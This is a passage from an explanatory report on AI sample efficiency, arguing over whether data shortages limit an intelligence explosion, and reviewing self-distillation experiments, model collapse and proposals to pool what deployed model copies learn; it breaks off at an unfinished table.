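In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that despite gains like these, there is little sign that AI developers have steadily improved sample efficiency. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers trained them on more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this, since it uses computing power to find correct solutions and then trains the model on them.

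Patel's main evidence is how much data models still need. A person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel rejects the usual reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome is far too small to hold the weights of a large model. He also argues that evolution can't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for each new professional skill.

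Larger models need less data, so they might close the gap. Patel's answer relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a developer divides computing power optimally between the two, the term for model size is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The model could then manage with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny beside a gap of 50,000 or more.

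This calculation shows that scaling up the Chinchilla recipe would not be enough, but it does not rule out a better recipe. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, which used scarce data and a well-tuned weight penalty, loss fell much faster with model size than in the Chinchilla law, and ensembles lowered it further. Even so, a fivefold saving in data is small compared with the difference between models and people.

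Several sources agree with Patel about the past. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a practitioner's essay, claims that better data matters far more than most changes to algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows that most software progress may have come from data quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's website, tested the claim directly, using an open model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. The models were small, and the experimenters warn that data quality may matter less for large ones, which have enough capacity to absorb both good and poor text.

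However, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* still finds some algorithmic progress each year when data and model size are fixed. That progress mostly saves computing power, though, and is weak evidence about sample efficiency.

Patel's other arguments are weaker. He notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months and takes this as a sign that data drives progress, since a rival can distil data from a public model but cannot copy its architecture or training tricks. But distillation copies skills whether they came from better data or better algorithms. If one company found an algorithm that learned mathematics from very few examples, a rival could still train on the resulting model's answers and catch up quickly.

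Similarly, the billions that AI companies spend on expert examples show that more data is worth buying, but they don't show how much data a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A company might reach 95% reliability with the first 10% of its examples and buy the other 90% to reach 99%.

The comparison with people is also disputed. The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap comes from people's prior knowledge and the large size of their brains. It cites an experiment in which players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than twenty when the designers disguised familiar objects such as ladders and keys. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that prior experience can't fully explain the gap, because no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

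These objections don't refute Patel's narrower claim. Models have gained many skills, but developers still supply large amounts of new data to teach each new one, so any improvement in sample efficiency during training has been small compared with the growth in skill. Models seem to learn more efficiently in context, since they can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once. But they lose what they learned when the context ends, unless it is saved somewhere.

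### Forethought's argument about learning algorithms

If models remain so hungry for data, a lack of data might prevent AI progress from accelerating. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues against this. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and the essay concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software keeps speeding up AI progress while computing power and human labour stay fixed. Its argument has four steps:

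1. AI can match human researchers at AI research while still needing far more data than they do to learn something new.
2. A trained network generalises poorly to new domains, but a learning algorithm generalises well.
3. Automated researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient algorithm on digital tasks, and it would probably work on most others.
4. With that algorithm, AI could learn most jobs from data that people could gather within months.

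AI might match human researchers because many copies can run at high speed, and because it has read an enormous amount about current machine learning. According to the essay, this stage could still take a while. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data on research judgement, and skills learned through reinforcement learning may not transfer well to the rest of the work.

The distinction between networks and algorithms matters more for premise 3. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm that trained it, can learn either game. Transformers were designed for text and now also handle images and sound. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people can use it to learn string theory. If this is right, the poor transfer between domains in Hu and colleagues' experiments is no obstacle, because the network itself doesn't need to transfer.

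These examples show that an algorithm can work in many domains, which is different from learning efficiently in them. Hernandez and colleagues mention that AlphaZero played 140 million games of Go. Transformers need large amounts of data for both text and images. Only the human example combines breadth with efficiency, and some of that efficiency may come from evolved expectations about objects and physical movement. Evolution produced broad transfer without testing for it, but an algorithm tuned on code and mathematics might acquire expectations that suit only those domains. Forethought proposes to keep testing candidate algorithms on very different digital tasks, such as computer games and obscure accounting software, and on a few real-world ones.

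#### The paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling

According to the essay, two shortages of data would slow the process. The first, the paradigm tax, occurs when AI invents a new technique. Current models can work with transformers because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about them, mostly written by people. A new technique would have no such literature, and a model that needs many examples would not learn it well from a single write-up. AI systems doing research could therefore match people on existing methods but fall behind them on techniques the systems had invented themselves. They could generate a large and varied set of examples of the new technique, but this takes time and computing power.

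The human-quality ceiling is roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or their work. Until they reach it, developers can improve a dataset by removing bad text or hiring better specialists. To go beyond it, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one and then training on the result. Forethought considers this feasible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but expects it to be harder than copying experts. If Patel is right that past progress came mostly from data, much of that progress came from approaching this ceiling, and forecasts that extend the trend beyond it may be too optimistic.

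The essay expects a delay because both problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first, so progress accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the total time.

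This example assumes that both steps are slowed by the same factor. But the second may be slowed more, because checking answers may get harder as AI moves further beyond what people can verify, and each new paradigm may have less in common with the human literature. If the first step took 50% longer than the expected four months and the second took six times the expected one month, both would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. That is a wide margin, but it depends on the original estimates of four months and one month, which are hypothetical.

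A bigger weakness is that the argument depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. Forethought suggests looking for it in better training from scratch, in-context learning, synthetic data or a new approach. The essay says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far, and leaves open whether training from scratch will ever match people. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI systems doing research with today's weaknesses could discover how to do it.

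A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI may need something close to human sample efficiency before it can speed up research very much, because good researchers develop judgement about a changing field from only a few experiments. AI would then already need the more sample-efficient algorithm it was supposed to find. The essay's notes partly answer this by suggesting that people could keep doing the parts of research where data are scarce, and that AI working alone could compensate with constant testing and much longer thinking. Whether this is enough depends on how much of research has scarce data.

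### Which kinds of distillation could improve learning

Most distillation only adds skills. A student that copies a specialist can need very few examples, as with the MNIST threes, but only because the specialist has already learned from many. The student can't save examples this way on a task that no teacher can do. Distillation also makes existing skills cheaper to use. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to developers distilling their best models into smaller ones.

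A student that has combined several specialists may still learn a related task from less data, as pretrained models did with Python. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this, although both teams had the starting checkpoint and the combined student to compare.

The case that distilling an ensemble improves learning is stronger, because it gets more out of a fixed amount of data and developers can apply it again to the next dataset. But if a method cuts the data needed by a factor of five, using it twice does not cut it by a factor of 25. The gains would compound only if the better models helped find better methods.

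Distillation could also preserve what a model learns in context. The model would solve problems with a manual in its context, and a student would learn to solve them without the manual. The student would gain a lasting skill from a small amount of text, but it might not learn any faster from the next manual.

A more ambitious approach would train the student to imitate good learning. For each of many tasks with different rules, a teacher that has seen thousands of examples would supply the target answers, and the student would have to match them after seeing only a handful. The student could do well only by getting better at inferring rules from little evidence, and researchers would test it on rules that neither model had seen. The cellular-automaton experiment makes this plausible, but it involved no teacher, so it does not show whether distillation would add anything.

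## What happens when a model is distilled from itself repeatedly

A specialist teacher can only pass on skills it acquired in separate training. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, usually given extra information or more time to think. This can work because models often do better with such help. If a model finds a good answer after a long search, developers can train it to give that answer immediately, and the improved model can then start its next search from a better position. If each round made the next more productive, a model could keep improving without a stronger teacher.

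### Search, then imitate

The clearest examples come from board games. In 2017, Anthony, Tian and Barber described expert iteration and applied it to Hex. A neural network suggests moves quickly, a slower tree search uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and the network then learns to imitate the search.

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses the same loop for chess, shogi and Go. For each position, its network gives every move a probability p and predicts the final result, v. The search explores many continuations and produces improved probabilities, π. Once the game has ended with result z, training reduces

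loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search and the network, so the search is the teacher and the network is the student. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search discovers that the first loses a piece and changes them to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. After training, the network favours the second move from the start, and the next search can spend its time looking further along that line.

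AlphaZero gets information from outside the network, even though it uses no human games. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so every game ends with a correct result that takes only computing power to produce. The network also plays against itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does.

Many questions have no such rules. For these, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The distillation step trains a new model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model then help the person with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a version on simple algorithmic problems in 2018.

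Here the new information is the person's judgement about how to split questions and combine answers. There is no final result to check against, so errors can build up. Suppose an answer depends on four others, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. If nobody catches any mistakes, the combined answer is right 81% of the time. At the next level, an answer that depends on four of these combined answers is right only 44% of the time.

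*Compositional Self-Improvement* applies a similar idea to tasks with a known structure. It builds training answers for large problems from a model's predictions on smaller ones it can already solve, then repeats the process. This steadily extended the range of problems the model could solve reliably. The method also discards combinations prone to systematic errors, but the trained models could still solve the kinds of problem this excluded from the training data. The method requires tasks that divide into parts in a known way, and many tasks do not.

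### The fix-and-break model

A simple model shows what happens over many rounds if the method of improvement stays the same. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, use it to analyse a model that repeatedly revises its own solutions. Each round fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. If accuracy is a, accuracy after the next round is

a′ = (1 − b)a + f(1 − a) = f + (1 − f − b)a

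Suppose a round of distillation corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and makes 10% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts with 40 right answers out of 100 would lose 4 of those in the first round and correct 18 of the other 60, ending with 54 right answers.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 40 | 54 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 70.5 |
| Gain (points) | | 14 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

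Accuracy stops changing when the round breaks as many answers as it fixes, so that ba = f(1 − a). Solving for a gives the limit

a* = f/(f + b)

which is 75% here. Since a* = f + (1 − f − b)a*, subtracting this from the first equation gives

a′ − a* = (1 − f − b)(a − a*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − f − b, or 0.6, so the distance falls from 35 points to 21, 12.6 and 7.6. The gains do not compound, since each is 40% smaller than the last.

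The limit depends on the ratio of f to b, and how quickly accuracy approaches it depends on their sum. If both rates double, to 60% and 20%, accuracy rises from 40% to 68% and then 73.6%, but the limit is still 75%. If the fix rate stays at 30% and the break rate falls to 5%, the limit rises to 86%. A model that starts above its limit gets worse. With the original rates, a model with 90% accuracy would fix 3 answers out of 100 and break 9, so its accuracy would fall to 84%.

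### Improving answers and improving the improver

Wu, Wang and colleagues measured these rates on competition mathematics. Their Qwen3 models attempted each problem once, then up to ten more times, each time given the previous solution. The models received no information about which answers were right. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model on two competitions, where 53.8% of its first attempts were right.

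| What the model saw (%) | Fix rate | Break rate | Predicted limit | Accuracy after ten revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full previous solution | 3.8 | 2.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Full solution, with instructions to correct it | 2.1 | 1.2 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| Previous final answer only | 7.0 | 4.0 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| Solution to a different problem | 14.4 | 13.8 | 49.6 | 50.6 |

(The limits are averages of separate calculations for the two competitions, so they differ slightly from f/(f + b) calculated from the rates shown.) An irrelevant solution led to the most fixes, but it also broke so many right answers that accuracy fell. The constant-rate calculation predicts the final accuracy well but underestimates how quickly accuracy rises. At constant rates of 3.8% and 2.0%, ten revisions would have raised accuracy only to about 59%, so the model probably fixed its easiest mistakes first.

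These revisions help only with the problem at hand. To make the gains last, Wu, Wang and colleagues distil them into the model's weights, with a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. Two parts of the training do different jobs:

- **Improving answers.** The student sees only the problem and learns to match a teacher that also sees a first solution.
- **Improving the improver.** The student sees the first solution and learns to match a teacher that sees the revised one instead.

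In an idealised version of this training, after n updates the student's first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1, and each of its revisions has the same effect as n + 1 of the original model's. But a stronger improver may not have a higher limit. In the example above, two revisions combined into one would fix 48% of wrong answers and break 16% of right ones, so the limit would stay at 75% because the ratio is still three to one.

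A third part, accelerated distillation, trains the student's first attempt to match the teacher that has seen the revised solution. The student's revisions get stronger with each update, so this target is further ahead each time. The distance to the limit after n updates is

aₙ − a* = (a₀ − a*) × λⁿ × Πᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 − γ + γλⁱ)

where λ is 1 − f − b and γ is the share of the first attempt's training that comes from the accelerated target. With λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the example becomes:

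| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40 | 54 | 62.4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 75 |
| Accelerated | 40 | 58.2 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 75 |

After ten updates, the accelerated student's first attempt corresponds on average to the original model's attempt 38.5, compared with attempt 11 for the ordinary student. The limit stays the same because the original model could have reached every attempt in the mixture by revising for long enough.

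In the experiments, training raised first-attempt accuracy across five competitions by 7.2, 6.1 and 4.1 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy after ten revisions also rose, by 10.8, 5.3 and 5.9 points. This may mean that training made the models better at revising, which the idealised version does not allow, or only that the untrained models had not reached their limits by then. On the two competitions in the first table, the trained 4-billion-parameter model reached 67.4% after its revisions, two points above the original model's predicted limit. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so the difference could easily be noise.

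The models also trained on the problems they were later tested on, though without the answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on one competition's problems and tested on others, its average gain was 2.4 or 3.1 points, depending on the training competition.

The method did help with some errors that majority voting would reinforce. On six problems where the original model's most common answer was wrong, the share of correct answers rose from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the most common answer became correct on two.

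### Repeated training with an answer key

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) check the model's solutions against an external answer key in each round. They start with about 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and a bigger set of questions with answers but no solutions. In each round, the model writes ten solutions per question. In the main version, the researchers then train the base model afresh on the correct solutions and the original 1,000.

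The method adds two steps. The first takes failed solutions that reached the right answer and then moved away from it, cuts them off at the right answer, and has the model finish them. The second removes solutions that repeat the same reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on medical questions and school mathematics for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
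| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution per question (STaR) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| All right solutions (ReST-EM) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| New method, imitation | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 |
| New method, right and wrong solutions paired | 62.45 | 70.86 | 72.16 | 73.35 |

With imitation, the new method gained 6.7 points in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The third gain was 43% of the second, and if that ratio held, all further rounds together would add about half a point. The final model still beat the 70.49% scored by a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the questions, and it used 42% fewer tokens than the starting model. Self-training can therefore be a good way to get more from an answer key, even if each round soon adds little.

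The gains probably fade because the model learns mostly from questions it can already answer. Even the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, failed to solve more than 500 of the medical questions. An answer key cannot help when every attempt at a question is wrong, and it can also accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a question with four options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including at least one right answer. This may partly explain why the medical questions benefited less than the mathematics.

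A model can keep a stable score in the training domain while getting worse in others. Over three rounds, an older method that pairs right and wrong solutions kept the 7-billion-parameter model between 91% and 92% on school mathematics, but the model's score on medical questions fell from 52.6% to 41.3%. The new method kept the medical score near 53.5%.

### When a model becomes a worse teacher

The fix-and-break model assumes that the improver stays the same, but repeated training can damage it. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do household tasks in a text-based world. After each task, the agent summarises what it did and the result. The model given this summary is the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's performance without the summary. The student then attempts new tasks and becomes the next teacher.

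Jin and colleagues ran two existing methods of this kind, OEL and SDPO, for three cycles. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks that differed from its training tasks.

| Success rate (%) | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OEL | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| SDPO | 57.0 | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
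| SDPO with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |

Both methods worked for one cycle, but by the third they had made the agent worse than at the start. An experiment that stopped after one cycle would not have shown this decline.

Training the model to act without a summary can also change how well it uses one, because both abilities depend on the same weights. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues gave successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter model the same tasks and the same helpful summaries. Without protection, the model got worse at using the summaries that were supposed to make it a good teacher, and its success rate with them fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third.

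ReSAIL makes three changes. It trains the student only on the 5% of steps where the summary changes the teacher's predictions most, gives each selected task equal weight, and penalises the student for drifting from the teacher when both are given the summary. The penalty resembles the frozen self teacher that Liang and colleagues used when combining specialists. With this penalty, the success rate with summaries rose from 58.9% to 70.3% over the same cycles.

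Selecting steps helped most at first, and the penalty mattered more later. With OEL on the 4-billion-parameter model, selection alone raised success from 39.6% to 61.5% in the first cycle, but success fell to 37.8% by the third. The full method reached 67.2%. Holding the student close to the teacher's behaviour without summaries worked almost as well, at 65.9%, so limiting how much the model changes may account for much of the benefit. The repeated measurements vary only the agent's sampling, not the training, and three cycles are too few to show where the gains would end.

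### Whether the gains reach new problems

SDPO also does poorly in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with reinforcement learning. Earlier coding results for SDPO came from testing it on the same problems it was trained on, with some of the checks on each program held back during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead used separate problems for training and testing.

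After 200 training steps, SDPO had raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the training problems by 23.1 points. The gain was still 18.4 points on checks it had not trained on, so its programs did not merely exploit particular checks. But its score on new problems fell by 2.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7. SDPO also lowered scores on new problems for the other two models tested, by 0.5 and 9.9 points.

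In science and tool use, SDPO and reinforcement learning reached similar average scores in the domains they trained on, 66.1% and 67.0% respectively, up from 49.6%. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry and often learned faster at first. But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while reinforcement learning on the same sciences raised it by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

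A second method, OPSD, gives the teacher a correct worked solution. The teacher also has thinking mode on, while the student answers mathematics problems with thinking mode off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied both differences to find out which one mattered. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.3% with thinking off.

| Student's accuracy with thinking off (%) | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
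| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher sees the correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Teacher sees no solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Teacher sees a solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Showing the teacher the correct solution made almost no difference, and the student did best when the teacher had no solution. The student also did not learn to reach the answer without lengthy reasoning. Students of thinking teachers wrote answers about three to six times as long as before and often reasoned at length even with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, the student's score rose only from 63.1% to about 65%, whichever solution the teacher had seen.

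This makes the gains that Wu, Wang and colleagues report harder to interpret, because their training builds on OPSD. Some of their improvement in first attempts might also occur if the teacher saw an irrelevant solution, and a control trained that way would help test this. Neither study rules out better versions of self-distillation. Adhinarta and colleagues tested two recipes, and ReSAIL shows that changes to a recipe can matter a lot.

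### Solving problems that were out of reach

The best evidence that self-distillation can extend a model's abilities comes from Wu, Kong and colleagues' *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. They then collected 197 problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, which left reinforcement learning with no successes to reward.

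For each one, the model compares a failed attempt with a correct solution and writes a hint that does not reveal the answer. The hinted model is the teacher. It continues the attempt from a point where the hint changes its predictions strongly, but it may use only tokens to which the unhinted student gives a probability above 2%. Suppose there are four possible next steps:

| | Factorise | Expand | Substitute | Refer to the hint |
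| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Allowed mixture | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

The rule removes the fourth step and rescales the teacher's other probabilities. The student then learns to try a substitution it would rarely have chosen, but does not learn to mention a hint it will not have in the test. Without the rule, the student solved 93% of the problems after one round of hints, but the solutions contained an average of 25 phrases that relied on privileged information. With the rule, it solved 32% after one round, and such phrases almost disappeared.

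Four rounds of hints produced verified solutions to 147 of the 197 problems (74.6%). Sampling the original model 128 times per problem solved only one of them. Fine-tuning on the new solutions and resuming reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on three later competitions to 66.8%, compared with 61.9% for continued reinforcement learning alone. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 57.4% with the added fine-tuning and 52.2% without it.

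These figures use each method's best checkpoint on the test competitions, which makes them somewhat optimistic. The share of problems that the larger model solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 78.9% to 80.1%, so on these competitions it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The smaller model's share rose more, from 66.0% to 72.6%. Both models got their new information from correct solutions that somebody had to supply. The experiment ran the full cycle of hints and training only once, so it does not show whether an improved model would gain as much from a second set of hard problems.

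### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on text from earlier models. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes that recur in earlier research: errors accumulate, and unlikely but valid outputs gradually disappear.

The second can happen by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's texts concern a rare disease, and its successor trains on 200 of the model's texts. There is a 13% chance that none of the 200 mentions the disease. In that case, a successor that learns only from those texts never writes about the disease, and neither do later models. If p is the share of texts of one kind and each generation trains on N samples, the chance that exactly one of two random texts is of that kind, 2p(1 − p), is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With N = 200, it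 falls on average to about 61% of its original value after 100 generations.

Real training sets are much larger, so this process alone would be slow. Choosing likely outputs makes it much faster. If a model uses a method 20% of the time and writes its training text at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, that method's share falls to 5.9% after one generation and 0.4% after two.

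**Retained real data** moves the model back toward the original distribution. If a share r of each generation's training data is real, the average gap between a topic's current and true frequency is multiplied by 1 − r each generation. With 10% real data, a topic that has vanished returns to 10% of its true frequency in the next generation and 19% in the one after. Zhong and colleagues keep their original 1,000 solutions in every round, but these make up about 3% of the final training data. The answer key and the fresh start from the base model probably do more to prevent collapse.

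**Outside verification** keeps many errors out of the next round's training data, but an imperfect check works worst on hard problems, where few of the model's answers are right. Suppose a check accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 40% of the model's answers are right, 86% of the accepted ones are. If 1% are right, only 9% of the accepted ones are, and training on them would mostly teach mistakes.

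Models can still gain a little without outside verification. Wang, Wang and colleagues give a model worked examples from its own earlier answers, then train it on the questions where these examples change its answer most. With no answer key, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points on four models. However, they tested only a single round of training, and a large change in an answer doesn't necessarily make it correct.

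**Harder tasks** are necessary because a model learns little from problems it can already solve. AlphaZero gets them automatically from a stronger opponent, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* builds them from smaller problems. Elsewhere, people or models have to write new tasks that are hard enough to teach something but not so hard that every attempt fails.

**Exploration** keeps unusual methods available. AlphaZero adds random noise to its search so it sometimes examines moves its network rates poorly. In language models, verification cannot prevent a loss of variety, because the remaining solutions may all be correct. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO produced fewer distinct programs per problem than reinforcement learning did, even as its scores on the training problems rose.

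## Pooling what deployed copies learn

Self-distillation tends to level off when a model gets no new information. A deployed model gets plenty of new information when customers reject its drafts, programs crash or suppliers fail to reply, but nearly all of it is lost when the session ends. In a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel argued that AI systems able to retain what they learn could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would learn while doing different jobs and combine what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without further algorithmic progress.

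Continual learning is the ability to keep learning over time. Patel compares current models to a line of saxophone students, each of whom gets one attempt and then writes notes for the next. No set of notes would enable a beginner to play well on the first try. The explosion would therefore require someone to solve continual learning first, and only then could it proceed without further algorithmic progress. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn office work as well as people do by 2032.

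The argument depends on four conditions:

- Each copy learns from its own work.
- Developers can extract the useful lessons from the record of that work.
- One model can absorb the lessons of many copies without some of them damaging others.
- Lessons from one job help with other jobs.

If lessons helped only in the job they came from, pooling them could still produce a model that does many jobs, but it would not make a new job easier to learn.

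### From a work session to shared weights

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, passes on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would go out and do jobs, then return their lessons to a "hive mind" model, which would distil them in batches. An essay from June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes how one agent's lessons could reach the weights. Put together, the loop would look like this:

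1. A copy works with someone for a week and keeps its instructions, attempts and results in its context.
2. The user approves or rejects the work.
3. If the user approves, the copy with the whole session in its context becomes the teacher. The student is the same model without the session, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's.
4. Developers combine the lessons from many copies in one shared model.
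5. They send out new copies of that model, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 is on-policy self-distillation, with the work session as the extra information. Each token's advantage is calculated as in MOPD, except that one model supplies both probabilities, one with the session in its context and one without. Suppose a copy has learned during the session that one supplier's invoices often lack an order number. On a new invoice, the model with the session gives a probability of 0.80 to the token that begins a check for the number, while the model without it gives 0.10. The advantage is log 8, or 2.08, so training makes the check more likely. Where the session doesn't change a token's probability, the advantage is about zero, so the student does not have to memorise the week's transcript.

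A longer context would be simpler, but it takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, compared with 0.075 bits of weights per token of training data. A million tokens of context would fill about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs store context more compactly, but the experience of thousands of copies would still be far too much to keep in context.

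Patel expects self-distillation to change only what the new task requires and leave other skills unchanged. Adhinarta and colleagues found losses in other domains, which is a reason to doubt this. Step 2 is also fragile, because a user may approve work that contains a mistake nobody has noticed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a reply to the 2025 essay that models are still worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning from each piece of feedback. He regards both as differences of degree, and thinks reinforcement learning on feedback from colleagues and on the model's own judgement could come to resemble how people learn at work.

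For step 4, developers could put all the sessions into one training run or train separate copies and combine them like specialists. Liang and colleagues kept about 97% of the gains when they combined six specialists, but combining a thousand copies, each from a different workplace, would be much harder. What the copies learn may also conflict. If one law firm wants every risk listed and another wants only the serious ones, the shared model has to learn which preference applies to which firm. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel acknowledged that merging many versions of the weights may be harder than updating one user's version, though he expects developers to manage it.

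### Continual learning in current systems

A narrow form of pooling already works, in which all users teach a system the same task. Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. According to Patel's June 2026 essay, no system has yet learned different things from different users in this way, because one person's sessions contain too little data for current training methods.

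Most other systems rely on notes. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (2026) describes how developers store large collections of text files and insert them into an agent's context when they seem relevant. This does not always work well. For example, Claude's memory may relate a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Still, *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using them.

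The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel along similar lines. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he thinks models would still transform the economy even if they stayed at roughly their current level and had no continual learning. Someone who wants help with editing could collect examples of their own style and give them to the model at the start of every session. This is a good answer to the claim that current models are of limited use. Notes also make it easy to pool facts, because adding a file doesn't overwrite anything. It is less clear that notes can pool skills, which was the point of the saxophone example.

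Skills probably have to go into the weights, where the main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. Developers reduce it by mixing old data with the new or by training only a low-rank adapter. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that adapters work for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

Google has tried changing the architecture. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when an input differs sharply from what it predicted, while the main model stays frozen. Another design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook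 on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. In his view, a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

To address these problems, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik propose a separate controller to manage how a system learns from observation and from action, according to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company whose goal is to build a trillion-parameter model that keeps learning.

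*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) comes close to Patel's loop. It proposes having models learn mainly from experience gathered in deployment, so that wider use gives them more to learn from. Its method, OEL, made Jin and colleagues' household agent worse over three cycles unless they added their safeguards. They did not test whether copies doing very different jobs could share what they learned.

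### A thousand copies in a thousand jobs

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each spend 1,000 hours learning a different job, and the developers then pool the lessons at no cost and without any loss. The shared model, and so every copy of it, can now do all 1,000 jobs. A thousand people could have learned the same jobs in the same time, but each would know only one.

The copies then move on to 1,000 new jobs, and the process repeats. The table shows how many hours each round takes under three assumptions.

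| Hours per round of 1,000 jobs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
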